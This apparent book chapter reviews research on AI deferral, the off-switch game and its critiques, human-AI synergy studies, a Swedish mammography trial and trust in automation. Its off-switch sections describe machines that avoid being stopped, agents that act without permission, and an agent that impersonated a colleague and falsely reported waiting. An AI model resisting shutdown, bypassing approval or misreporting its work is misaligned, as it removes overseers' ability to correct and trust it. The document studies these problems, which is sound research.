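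A system can learn such changes from experience, but its choice of when to defer limits what it experiences. In the setting that Saketos and colleagues studied, the system learns whether an answer was right only if it sends the question to an expert. If it starts out overconfident about some group of answers, it accepts them all and never gets the feedback that would correct it. Their algorithm therefore starts by treating the machine as unreliable, and defers until enough expert reviews show otherwise.

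The experiments used small language models that answered each question 20 times, with the share of matching answers as the measure of confidence. On medical exam questions, when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79 percent of the time and the smaller one 68 percent. One rule treated the share of matching answers as the probability of being right. Its extra loss, compared with a policy that knew the true accuracies, was 20 to 65 times that of the best learning method. On two sets of mathematics problems, agreement was a much better guide to accuracy, and the same rule was competitive. A bank or hospital can't assume that a confidence measure that works on one kind of question will work on another.

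A designer can also break the cycle with random checks. Suppose the bank thoroughly investigates 2 percent of the payments that the software decides alone, including 50 of the 2,500 payments to new shops. If the software were 95 percent accurate on those payments, as stated, two or three of the 50 verdicts would be wrong, but the bank would find about 12. Even if each investigation cost as much as a wrong verdict, the bank would spend 50 to discover a problem that had cost it 250.

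### Agents that don't stop to ask

An AI agent on a long task has to recognise when to stop and ask for help. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using a language model to annotate each run. Errors typically entered less than a fifth of the way through. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31 percent of all the runs, but the response never removed the error. The study shows that an agent can have good reason to ask for help and carry on without asking, but because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents catch their mistakes.

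Agents also need to know how to ask. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A rule for when to defer would not have helped, because the agent had already deferred to the wrong person and had no rule for when to give up.

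### Why unforeseen situations defeat the rule

A confidence score is based on the categories and data the designers provided. Software that sorts payments into "honest" and "fraudulent" has to divide 100 percent between those two labels, even for a payment unlike any in its data.

Suppose criminals invent a fraud that uses small donations to fake charities. The software has seen millions of small, honest donations, so it gives the fraudulent ones a 97 percent chance of being honest and, under the rule, doesn't refer them to the analyst. Raising the threshold above 97 percent would refer them, but along with a large number of ordinary payments. Recalibrating the software on last year's payments wouldn't help, because the new fraud isn't among them. This is ontological uncertainty again, and a rule based on stated confidence is unlikely to call for a person when one would be most useful.

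Designers can add a separate test for unusual cases, but it compares cases only on features chosen in advance, and a small donation may look normal on all of them. Random checks would eventually find the fraud. So would an analyst who can look at any payment without being asked and might notice that several charities share an address. People should therefore be able to step into a decision even when the machine hasn't requested help. Uber's software didn't alert Rafaela Vasquez in time, but she could have braked at any moment if she had been watching.

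### The most a pair can achieve

Even a perfect deferral rule can't do better than the two parties' answers allow. If the pair always uses either the machine's answer or the person's, it can be right only when at least one of them is. Its maximum accuracy is therefore

1 − P(both wrong)

Suppose the software and the analyst each judge the same 100 payments, with these results:

| | Analyst right | Analyst wrong |
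|---|---|---|
| Software right | 76 | 9 |
| Software wrong | 12 | 3 |

Of 100 payments, the software is right on 85 and the analyst on 88, but at least one of them is right on 97. If their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, both would be wrong on 12 payments. The team could then get at most 88 right, the same as the analyst alone, so the software would add nothing.

Reaching 97 would require picking the right party in all 21 disagreements. Always siding with the analyst gets 12 of them right, so a deferral rule has to get at least 13 right to improve on the analyst alone. Tossing a coin would bring the pair's total to about 86.5, worse than the analyst alone. The pair could exceed 97 if they can reach an answer that neither would have given separately, for example if the software's records remind the analyst of an earlier case.

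### Trautman's floor

In *A Mathematical Theory of Human Machine Teaming*, Trautman (2017) observes that teams often do worse than either member would alone, and proposes that a team should, at a minimum, perform no worse than either member. The team should do at least as well as the machine alone when its model of the person is bad, and at least as well as the person alone when the machine is unreliable.

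Many shared-control systems combine commands by taking a weighted average:

team command = K_h × person's command + K_R × machine's command, with K_h + K_R = 1

Suppose a person and a powered wheelchair's software are steering towards a pillar. The person turns 30 degrees left and the software turns 30 degrees right. Either turn would miss the pillar, but if the wheelchair averages the two with equal weights, it drives straight into it. Trautman treats switching control, including deferral, as the special case of weighted averaging in which one party's weight is 1 and the other's is 0. Switching avoids this collision, but it ignores whatever the party with zero weight knows.

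Trautman's alternative uses a joint probability model of where the person, the machine and everything around them will go, and picks the most probable combination of paths. In one thought experiment, a robot under shared control approaches a crowd waiting for a lift and calculates that the best route is to the right. The person hears a bell, knows that the lift is coming and that the crowd will block the right side, and steers left. The joint model can use the person's steering as evidence about the crowd, even though the robot cannot interpret the bell.

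Trautman wants the team to do at least as well as its better member, regardless of the complexity of the surroundings, the quality of the interface, the accuracy of the model of the person, or the reliability of either party. That is too much to guarantee. Suppose the software and the analyst disagree about every payment, the same one is always right, and the bank has no evidence about which. If the bank chooses the software with probability q, its accuracy is q if the software is the reliable one and 1 − q if the analyst is. No value of q matches the better party in both situations. The team can meet the requirement only with some evidence about who is right and when, and bad evidence can make it do worse than its better member. Trautman reports proofs that the joint model meets the requirement in a variety of circumstances, but the requirement is meant to hold in all of them. It is still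 a useful test, because a designer can compare the team with each member working alone.

### The off-switch game

The bank's software and its analyst at least agree on what counts as a mistake. A machine may also be unsure what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when such a machine would have a reason to let a person stop it. Their basic result rests on these premises:

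- **Shared aim.** The machine tries to do what is best for the person, as the person values it, and has no separate goal of its own.
- **Uncertainty.** The machine doesn't know how good its proposed action would be for the person, but it can assign probabilities.
- **A faultless person.** The person knows how good the action would be, approves it if it would help and vetoes it if it would do harm.
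- **Three options.** The machine can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for an answer. Switching off is worth 0.
- **A single, free question.** The game is played once, asking costs nothing, and the person's answer is the only further information the machine can get about the action's value.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If the machine waits, a faultless person approves the good action and vetoes the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6. Leaving the off switch alone therefore raises the expected value by 4. The same reasoning applies whenever the action has any chance of causing harm, however small.

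If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, they approve a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

At e = 0.4 this equals 2, so the machine no longer gains by waiting. If the person is wrong more often than that, the machine estimates that it would do better by acting without permission. The more confident the machine is, the lower the error rate at which this happens.

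| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a faultless person | Error rate at which waiting loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

When gains and losses are equal, the limit is the machine's own probability of being wrong. This is the bank's deferral rule with free questions.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to any set of beliefs and let the person's error rate differ between good and bad actions. Someone who approves everything makes no mistakes about good actions but is always wrong about bad ones. In the example, waiting for that person is worth 6 − 4, or 2, the same as acting without asking. Approval fatigue can therefore make a veto worthless even when the button still works.

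Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. They also showed that making a machine as uncertain as possible is not a solution, because an underconfident machine asks when it should act and becomes much less useful, especially when it has many possible actions. The machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so calibrating its uncertainty about its aims matters as much as calibrating its uncertainty about facts.

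### Objections and replies

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the premise about the person is too strong. People sometimes lie about what they want or deceive themselves, and machines mishear them. In Neth's example, an assistant is considering an expensive hotel for its user. It treats every value from −10 to 90 as equally likely for the booking, so it is 90 percent sure the user would want it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a faultless user is worth 40.5. If the user's answer is misleading more than about 1.2 percent of the time, the assistant does better by not asking. This limit is much lower than the 10 percent given in the table above for the same confidence, because a wrongly approved booking loses only 5 on average, while a wrongly rejected one loses 45.

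Neth also questions whether a machine would always value the person's answer. A machine can prefer to avoid information that might mislead it if it is designed to give extra weight to the worst outcome, or if it isn't certain it will draw the right conclusions from new evidence.

One reply is that a good assistant shouldn't always obey. *The Veto Variable* cites Milli and colleagues, who found that a machine with a good model of an imperfect person can serve that person better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following every order. Neth accepts that this makes sense if the machine's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the game was meant to help designers who can't write down exactly what people want, and they may find it just as hard to give a machine the right beliefs about it.

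*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what happens when designers give the machine a faulty model of a person's values. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader theory behind the game. It describes how a machine learns a person's aims by interacting with them. In Carey's example, there is a 10 percent chance that this model contains a sign error. Half the time, the error leads the machine to take a path that leaves the person 50 worse off, whatever they order. That 5 percent chance of losing 50 lowers the expected result by 2.5, more than the most the person could gain, which is 2. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine still calculates that continuing is better.

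When Carey instead hard-coded the machine to stop on command, the person could get an expected value of 0.9, and the designers had to get only one small part of the program right. But the faulty version would take any available route that avoided the point where the person could stop it. Rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown could make it shut down even when it was working properly, if the reward was large enough.

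In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) relaxed the assumption that the machine asks the person only once and that asking has no downside. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the person tells the machine to shut down after it proposes a harmful action. The machine learns that this action is bad, but another might be good, so it can do better by staying on and proposing that one in the next round. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this particular problem, because "shut down" then means that no other action is worth trying.

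People also make more mistakes when they judge long plans. The machine could ask about one small step at a time, but then a person has to answer more questions. If asking lowers the payoff by 1 in the earlier example, waiting is worth 5 − 10e and loses its advantage at an error rate of 30 percent instead of 40. An assistant that asks before picking up each mug is useless, so the best policy is sometimes to act without asking. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the use of limited human attention as a separate problem from learning what the person wants.

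Freedman and Gleave think less than full deference may be acceptable. In their examples, a machine that doesn't shut down usually pauses or asks about something else, and is unlikely to carry out the plan the person has just rejected. They also say that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues never claimed to have solved Carey's problem. These are fair replies, but the person is protected only if the machine's uncertainty is well calibrated. If a machine is wrongly certain that its user loves vanilla, it may dismiss a request for chocolate on the assumption that the user won't admit to loving vanilla.

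Private information can stop a machine from deferring even when the person never makes a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has found code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the old or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely.

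| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which is worth 1.75. If the assistant could tell the user which kind of code it had, the user could choose correctly every time, and asking would be worth 2. This supports requiring a machine to explain its proposal when it asks for approval. But Garber and colleagues also found that limited communication can make the best machine defer less, so adding a short explanation may not make a machine defer more.

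Machines may also stop deferring when several of them share a supervisor. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, describe two agents that each control an advertising campaign and can ask the same fallible marketing manager for approval. Each expects its own campaign to make money and the other's to lose it. If the other campaign is off, each agent prefers to ask. But when both can run, an agent that asks risks the manager approving only the other campaign, so both launch without permission. This problem disappears if the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values, but the campaigns in the example share a budget, so their values don't add up this way. A company that tests its agents one at a time wouldn't find the problem.

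*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) offers a solution that doesn't depend on the machine being unsure of the person's aims. The machine has separate scores for deference, keeping the off switch available, truthfulness, avoiding large side effects and doing its task, and the first four take strict priority over the task. Nayebi proves that such a machine defers in a single-round game with private information. For longer tasks, the paper proves an upper limit on the probability of a safety violation, which holds even if the machine has learned each score slightly wrong. A large error of the kind Carey described could still defeat this design.

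A machine that puts deference first will sometimes wait even when acting is worth more. If the person in the first example is wrong half the time, waiting is worth 1 and acting is worth 2, but the machine still waits. That may be the wrong choice for a restaurant booking, but I think it is usually the right one for an action nobody can undo, because the machine could be wrong about how often the person makes mistakes.

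## Whether a person and a machine together decide better than either alone

A hospital that gives its doctors a diagnostic program usually wants to know whether they do better with it than without it. Researchers call this improvement augmentation. Synergy is harder to achieve because the doctor and program together must beat both the doctor alone and the program alone. If a pair shows augmentation without synergy, and the program is better than the doctor, the hospital would get more diagnoses right by using the program alone.

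*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that shows how much the baseline matters. The researchers kept the participant pool, the interface and the AI's accuracy the same across tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Pair against person | Pair against better party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
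| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

On the hotel reviews, the pairs did worse than the AI alone. Comparing the pairs only with people working alone would miss this, because the pairs did better than people on both tasks, and by a wider margin on the hotel reviews.

On the bird pictures, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes per 100. On the reviews, they introduced four more mistakes per 100 than they corrected. The reviews also left plenty of room for synergy, because at least one of the two, person or AI, would have been right about 88 percent of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The figures fit that explanation, but two tasks are too few to establish it.

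### What the experiments show on average

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well the person, the AI and the pair each performed. They expressed the 370 resulting comparisons as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. On average, the pairs scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average pair would score 6.4 points above the person and 2.3 points below the better of the two.

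The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with.

| Experiments | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision tasks (choosing among set options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (open-ended work) | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The gain on creation tasks is estimated from only 34 comparisons and could be zero, although results were significantly better on creation tasks than on decision tasks. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing what the AI produced. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, but this estimate is far too uncertain to rely on.

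The synergy test is slightly biased against the pair because it compares the pair with the higher of two measured scores. Suppose a person and an AI each have a true accuracy of 80 percent, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. The higher score will average nearly 82 percent, so a pair whose true accuracy is also 80 percent will seem almost 2 points worse. The bias disappears when one party is clearly better, so it can't explain the large losses in experiments where the AI was well ahead. Results also varied far more between experiments than they would by chance, so the overall average is a poor forecast for any particular team.

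The AI systems in these experiments are now old, and few of them were generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found much the same pattern in an almost entirely new set of studies. Pairs outperformed people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. They did worse, by 0.35, than whichever of the person or the AI performed better alone.

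Only 171 of those comparisons included the AI working alone, so most of the research can't show whether the person added anything. Dividing the labour between the person and the AI was associated with better results on both measures. However, the analysis tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide labour may differ from the others in other ways.

AI agents also did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different company check another 30, though models from different companies can make the same errors. The analysis included only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so it probably misses the newest models. I doubt that better models will raise synergy by themselves, because the better the AI is alone, the harder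 it is for a person to improve on it.

### Learning when to overrule the machine

People in these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback on whether each decision was right.

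Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, synergy was negative (g = −0.31). With both, synergy tended to be positive (g = 0.3), but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate came from 24 comparisons. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

People may need feedback to learn how to judge a program's answers from its explanations. Suppose a program identifies birds and highlights the part of the picture it used. After seeing 50 pictures along with the correct answers, someone might notice that the program is usually wrong when it highlights the branch. Without the correct answers, they could only judge whether the explanation sounds reasonable.

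None of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the difference could come from the tasks or the people. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary only the feedback. They also looked at three studies with results for each trial, and found that people learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. That would stop people from making a better AI's decisions worse, but to produce synergy they also have to learn where the AI fails, because someone who always agrees with it can't improve on it.

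Feedback at work is often slow. A radiologist who misses a breast cancer may not find out until the patient develops symptoms a year later, and may never find out.

### Dividing the work in Swedish breast screening

All 370 comparisons in the 2024 analysis came from laboratory or online experiments. The best evidence from real work is MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading of every scan by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*.

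*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
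| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent, and they detected 29 percent more cancers, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports.

AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* overstates the main result. The data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI support was no more than 20 percent worse, and it narrowly passed that test.

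The higher detection rate also needs careful interpretation. The figures imply that radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI than without it (6.4 versus 5.0). But interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

Even so, the trial strongly supports dividing the work between radiologists and AI. The AI directed second readings to the scans where they were most likely to help, while radiologists still judged every scan. The radiologists did at least about as well with far fewer readings. The trial can't show that radiologists and AI together do better than either alone, because no group had its scans read by AI alone. It also can't separate the benefit of choosing who got a second reading from the benefit of marking suspicious areas.

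### Doctors with a language model

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model assistant that cites medical sources, and could change their own. The paper reports that accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Readers can also use its counts to calculate how accurate CORA would have been alone on the same questions.

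| | Right answers out of 736 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians with CORA | 608 | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| At least one of them right | 692 | 94.0% |

The physicians gained almost 12 points from CORA, but the pair did about 5 points worse than CORA would have done alone. Most of that loss came from physicians turning down good advice. They kept their wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where only CORA was right, and gave up their right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where only they were right.

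When CORA gave a wrong answer, physicians who thought a source supported it abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no source seemed to support it. Like an explanation, a citation here is useful only to the extent that the reader can check it.

These were exam questions, and Chanda and colleagues used only those for which CORA had judged its retrieved evidence sufficient. A dermatologist seeing a patient can also look at the rash from another angle or ask how long it has been there. On the other hand, CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model that was well behind the best models when the study appeared.

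### When the machine is far better alone

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in Science of MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents as they question a simulated patient, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2 percent of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1 percent. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3 and 46.8 percent.

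Hard cases exaggerate the machine's advantage over doctors in medicine as a whole. Specialists or teams usually handle such patients, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that the comparison included neither. When a patient's file lacked an answer, the simulation could make one up, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*. But GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9 percent of the hard cases right, so the advantage doesn't depend on Microsoft's elaborate system. It also extends beyond simulations. An OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors when researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center ran tests that included real emergency patients' records, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

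Suppose one of the generalists in Microsoft's study had the final say over the system's diagnoses, and that the doctor's mistakes were unrelated to the system's. In 100 hard cases, only the doctor would be right in about 6, and only the system in about 53. If the doctor corrected the system in all 6 but wrongly overruled it in 7 of the 53, more patients would be misdiagnosed than if the system had decided alone. In practice, the doctor would probably have fewer than 6 errors to correct, because cases the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for people as well.

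This calculation assumes the doctor and the system have the same information, but in a clinic the doctor can gather more. Google's AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients, exchanged written messages with 98 people before their appointments at a Boston practice. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that the eventual diagnosis was first on the chatbot's list in 56 percent of cases and among the top three in 75 percent. AMIE didn't have full medical records and couldn't examine anyone, and the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* describes a simulation in which experienced doctors were better than a newer Google system at physical examinations and at noticing critical warning signs.

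Some of the doctor's advantages come from access to information, and a hospital could remove them by giving the AI the patient's record and a better camera. These advantages are a good reason to have a doctor collect evidence today, but a weaker reason to let the doctor overrule the AI's diagnosis from that evidence.

### Reasons that don't depend on average accuracy

Keeping a person involved can be worthwhile even if the pair makes more errors than the machine alone, provided those errors do less harm. Suppose that in 1,000 cases an AI alone makes 100 minor errors, each with a harm score of 1, and five disastrous ones, each with a score of 100, for a total of 600. With a doctor checking, there are 140 minor errors and two disastrous ones, so accuracy is lower but total harm falls to 340. Vaccaro and colleagues make this argument for radiology and bail decisions, but it holds only if people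 catch the disastrous errors. A hospital has to measure that separately, because an accuracy score counts every error the same.

Other reasons for involving a person would remain even if the machine never made a mistake. A correct diagnosis of a slow-growing cancer doesn't settle whether an 80-year-old man should have surgery, since that depends on what he wants from the years he has left. Patients may also accept a machine's advice because they trust the person who passes it on. In TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, Adam Rodman of Beth Israel Deaconess said research suggests that trust in medical AI comes from patients' relationships with human providers. The law may require someone to answer for the decision, and a hospital needs doctors who can still diagnose patients if the system goes down.

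The doctor could examine the patient, discuss the options and take responsibility for the treatment without redoing every diagnosis. The system's diagnosis would stand unless the doctor had evidence the system lacked. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which is about research, similarly warns against keeping a person only "ceremonially" in the loop. If a hospital does give doctors the final say for legal or ethical reasons, it should measure how many more diagnoses are wrong as a result. It could record the system's diagnosis before the doctor sees it, then compare the system's diagnosis and the doctor's with what the patient turned out to have.

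The value of someone who can stop the system is harder to measure. A doctor watched every AMIE conversation live and never had to stop one for safety, although the supervisors noted one hallucination and stepped in with clarifications in five conversations. With no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, so the result doesn't show that the clinic could do without supervisors. At a practice with 10,000 such conversations a year, a 3 percent rate would mean 300 conversations that someone needed to stop.

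## Trust and reliance

A doctor who has watched 98 chatbot interviews without having to stop one will probably watch the next 98 less closely. That could be a mistake or a sensible use of time, depending on how good the chatbot is. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as a person's attitude that a machine or another person will help them achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose.

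Reliance is behaviour, and it doesn't always follow trust. Rafaela Vasquez relied on Uber's car whenever she looked away from the road, but she might have been bored rather than trusting. An operator can also trust a machine but leave it off because setting it up takes longer than doing the job by hand. *Trust Us* proposes that people weigh their trust against the risk they perceive before deciding to rely on something. The same person may therefore let a chatbot choose a restaurant but not a drug dose.

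Lee and See also distinguish compliance from reliance in a narrower sense. When software checks a drone's pictures for threats, the operator complies by acting on a "danger" alert, and relies on the software by not checking the pictures when it reports no threats. False alarms should mainly weaken compliance, and missed threats should mainly weaken reliance, so a single trust score may not show which one has gone wrong.

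Trustworthiness is a property of the machine and depends on how well it does the job. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See add that trust should have good resolution, meaning that it changes noticeably when the machine's ability changes. If a car's software is 99 percent reliable in sunshine and 60 percent reliable in fog, a driver whose trust stays at about 80 percent, close to the average, trusts it far too little in sunshine and far too much in fog.

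### Why more trust is not the goal

Reliance can turn out in four ways.

| | Machine is right | Machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person relies on it | Good result | Over-reliance (misuse) |
| Person doesn't rely on it | Under-reliance (disuse) | Chance to avoid the error |

Lee and See give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty kept relying on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

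A single bad result doesn't prove that the person was wrong to rely on the machine. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time should usually follow a machine that is right 95 percent of the time, even though they will sometimes follow it when it is wrong. To judge reliance, researchers have to count how often people follow or reject the machine when it is right and when it is wrong, over many decisions. This requires knowing when the machine was right.

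Raising trust makes people accept more of a system's answers, both right and wrong. If a friendlier voice persuades a user to accept five more right answers and five more wrong ones, the user gains at most five good decisions and may lose as many. Lee and See therefore tell designers to aim for appropriate trust, "not greater trust".

It is easy to increase trust in a machine without improving it. In studies that Lee and See review, readers trusted a research article more when it came with a formal photograph of its author, and pilots were more likely to follow a system's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. The Straits Times describes a simulated emergency in which students followed robots away from the fire exits. A chatbot's fluent prose could similarly increase people's trust in it.

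A less capable machine can be the better choice if people can tell when it will fail. For example, a driver can take over in fog from software that is right 90 percent of the time and fails only in fog, but can't tell when to take over from software that is right 95 percent of the time and fails without any pattern.

### What changes people's trust

Researchers have identified more than two dozen factors that influence trust. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) groups them by whether they relate to the person, the machine or the surroundings. An early meta-analysis of trust in robots, which *Evolving Trust in Robots* set out to extend, found that the robot's performance and other attributes mattered most. The surroundings had a moderate influence, and there was little evidence that the user's characteristics mattered.

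More recent work does find differences between users. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) asked 240 people to estimate an AI assistant's accuracy before they had seen it work. Their estimates were about 8 percentage points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation.

People's trust in a machine depends on the pattern of its failures as well as their number. Lee and See report that a small, unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large, constant one, because people learn to work around the constant fault. Early failures also have a lasting effect, and people trust a machine less if it starts badly and improves than if it starts well and declines. Estimates of the reliability below which trust collapses range from 60 to 90 percent.

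*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) summarises two well-known findings that seem to conflict. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, a tendency that became known as algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's in structured tasks.

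These findings are consistent with each other if people expect a lot from machines and react strongly when they see one fail. Lee and See cite research in which people who expected perfect automation stopped using it when it proved imperfect. People who never learn whether the advice was right have no errors to react to. People's confidence in their own ability also matters. Errors by a car's navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were more confident that they could find their own way. We should therefore expect the most aversion where people can see the machine's errors and think they could do better.

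*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites work showing that people trust the same text more when it is labeled as written by a person. Errors in the text can't explain this difference. People also don't always act on their stated preferences. In one study that Lee and See reviewed, participants said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to reject the automated ones.

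People's trust in a machine can also carry over to tasks where it isn't justified. In the 2026 experiment, the same simulated assistant was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel planning and 90 percent on questions about pictures. Participants whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next, unrelated task with an estimate about 3 points higher. In older industrial experiments, however, a fault in one automatic controller didn't reduce operators' trust in similar but independent ones. One possible reason for the difference is that people use a chatbot for every task through the same window, while controllers look like separate machines.

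### A model of changing trust

Guo and Yang's model treats trust as the share of successes in a person's total experience with the machine:

trust = S / (S + F)

S is the total weight of the successes and F is the total weight of the failures. Each person has their own weight for a success and for a failure, and starts with values of S and F that represent their attitude before any experience.

If a person has seen a machine succeed nine times and fail once, and each outcome has a weight of 1, their trust is 9/10, or 0.90. If the machine then fails again and this failure has a weight of 3, the weighted failure total F rises from 1 to 4, and trust falls to 9/13, or 0.69. The machine needs 27 more successes to bring trust back to 0.90 (36/40). A machine that is right 90 percent of the time has only about a 6 percent chance of succeeding 27 times in a row, so another failure will probably interrupt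 the recovery.

The model also explains why trust becomes steadier with experience. If the person had started with 90 successes and 10 failures, the same new failure would have lowered trust only to 0.87, though recovery would still take 27 successes. If every failure counts three times as much as a success, trust in a machine that is 90 percent reliable eventually settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. This underestimates how often the machine is right, but it may be reasonable for someone whom a failure harms three times as much as a success helps.

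Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who rated their trust in four simulated drones after each of 100 trials. For each person, the model learned from the first ten ratings, every tenth rating after that, and data from the other participants. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. Most people gave failures more weight than successes. The model did worse for people whose trust swung widely, and a few "disbelievers" reported very low trust almost regardless of what the drones did.

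However, these are predictions of ratings, and a designer usually needs to predict reliance. Lee and See report that another model, in which the effect of a fault fades over time, accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variation in operators' overall patterns of reliance. That is a good fit, but fitting a pattern of past choices is easier than predicting someone's next choice.

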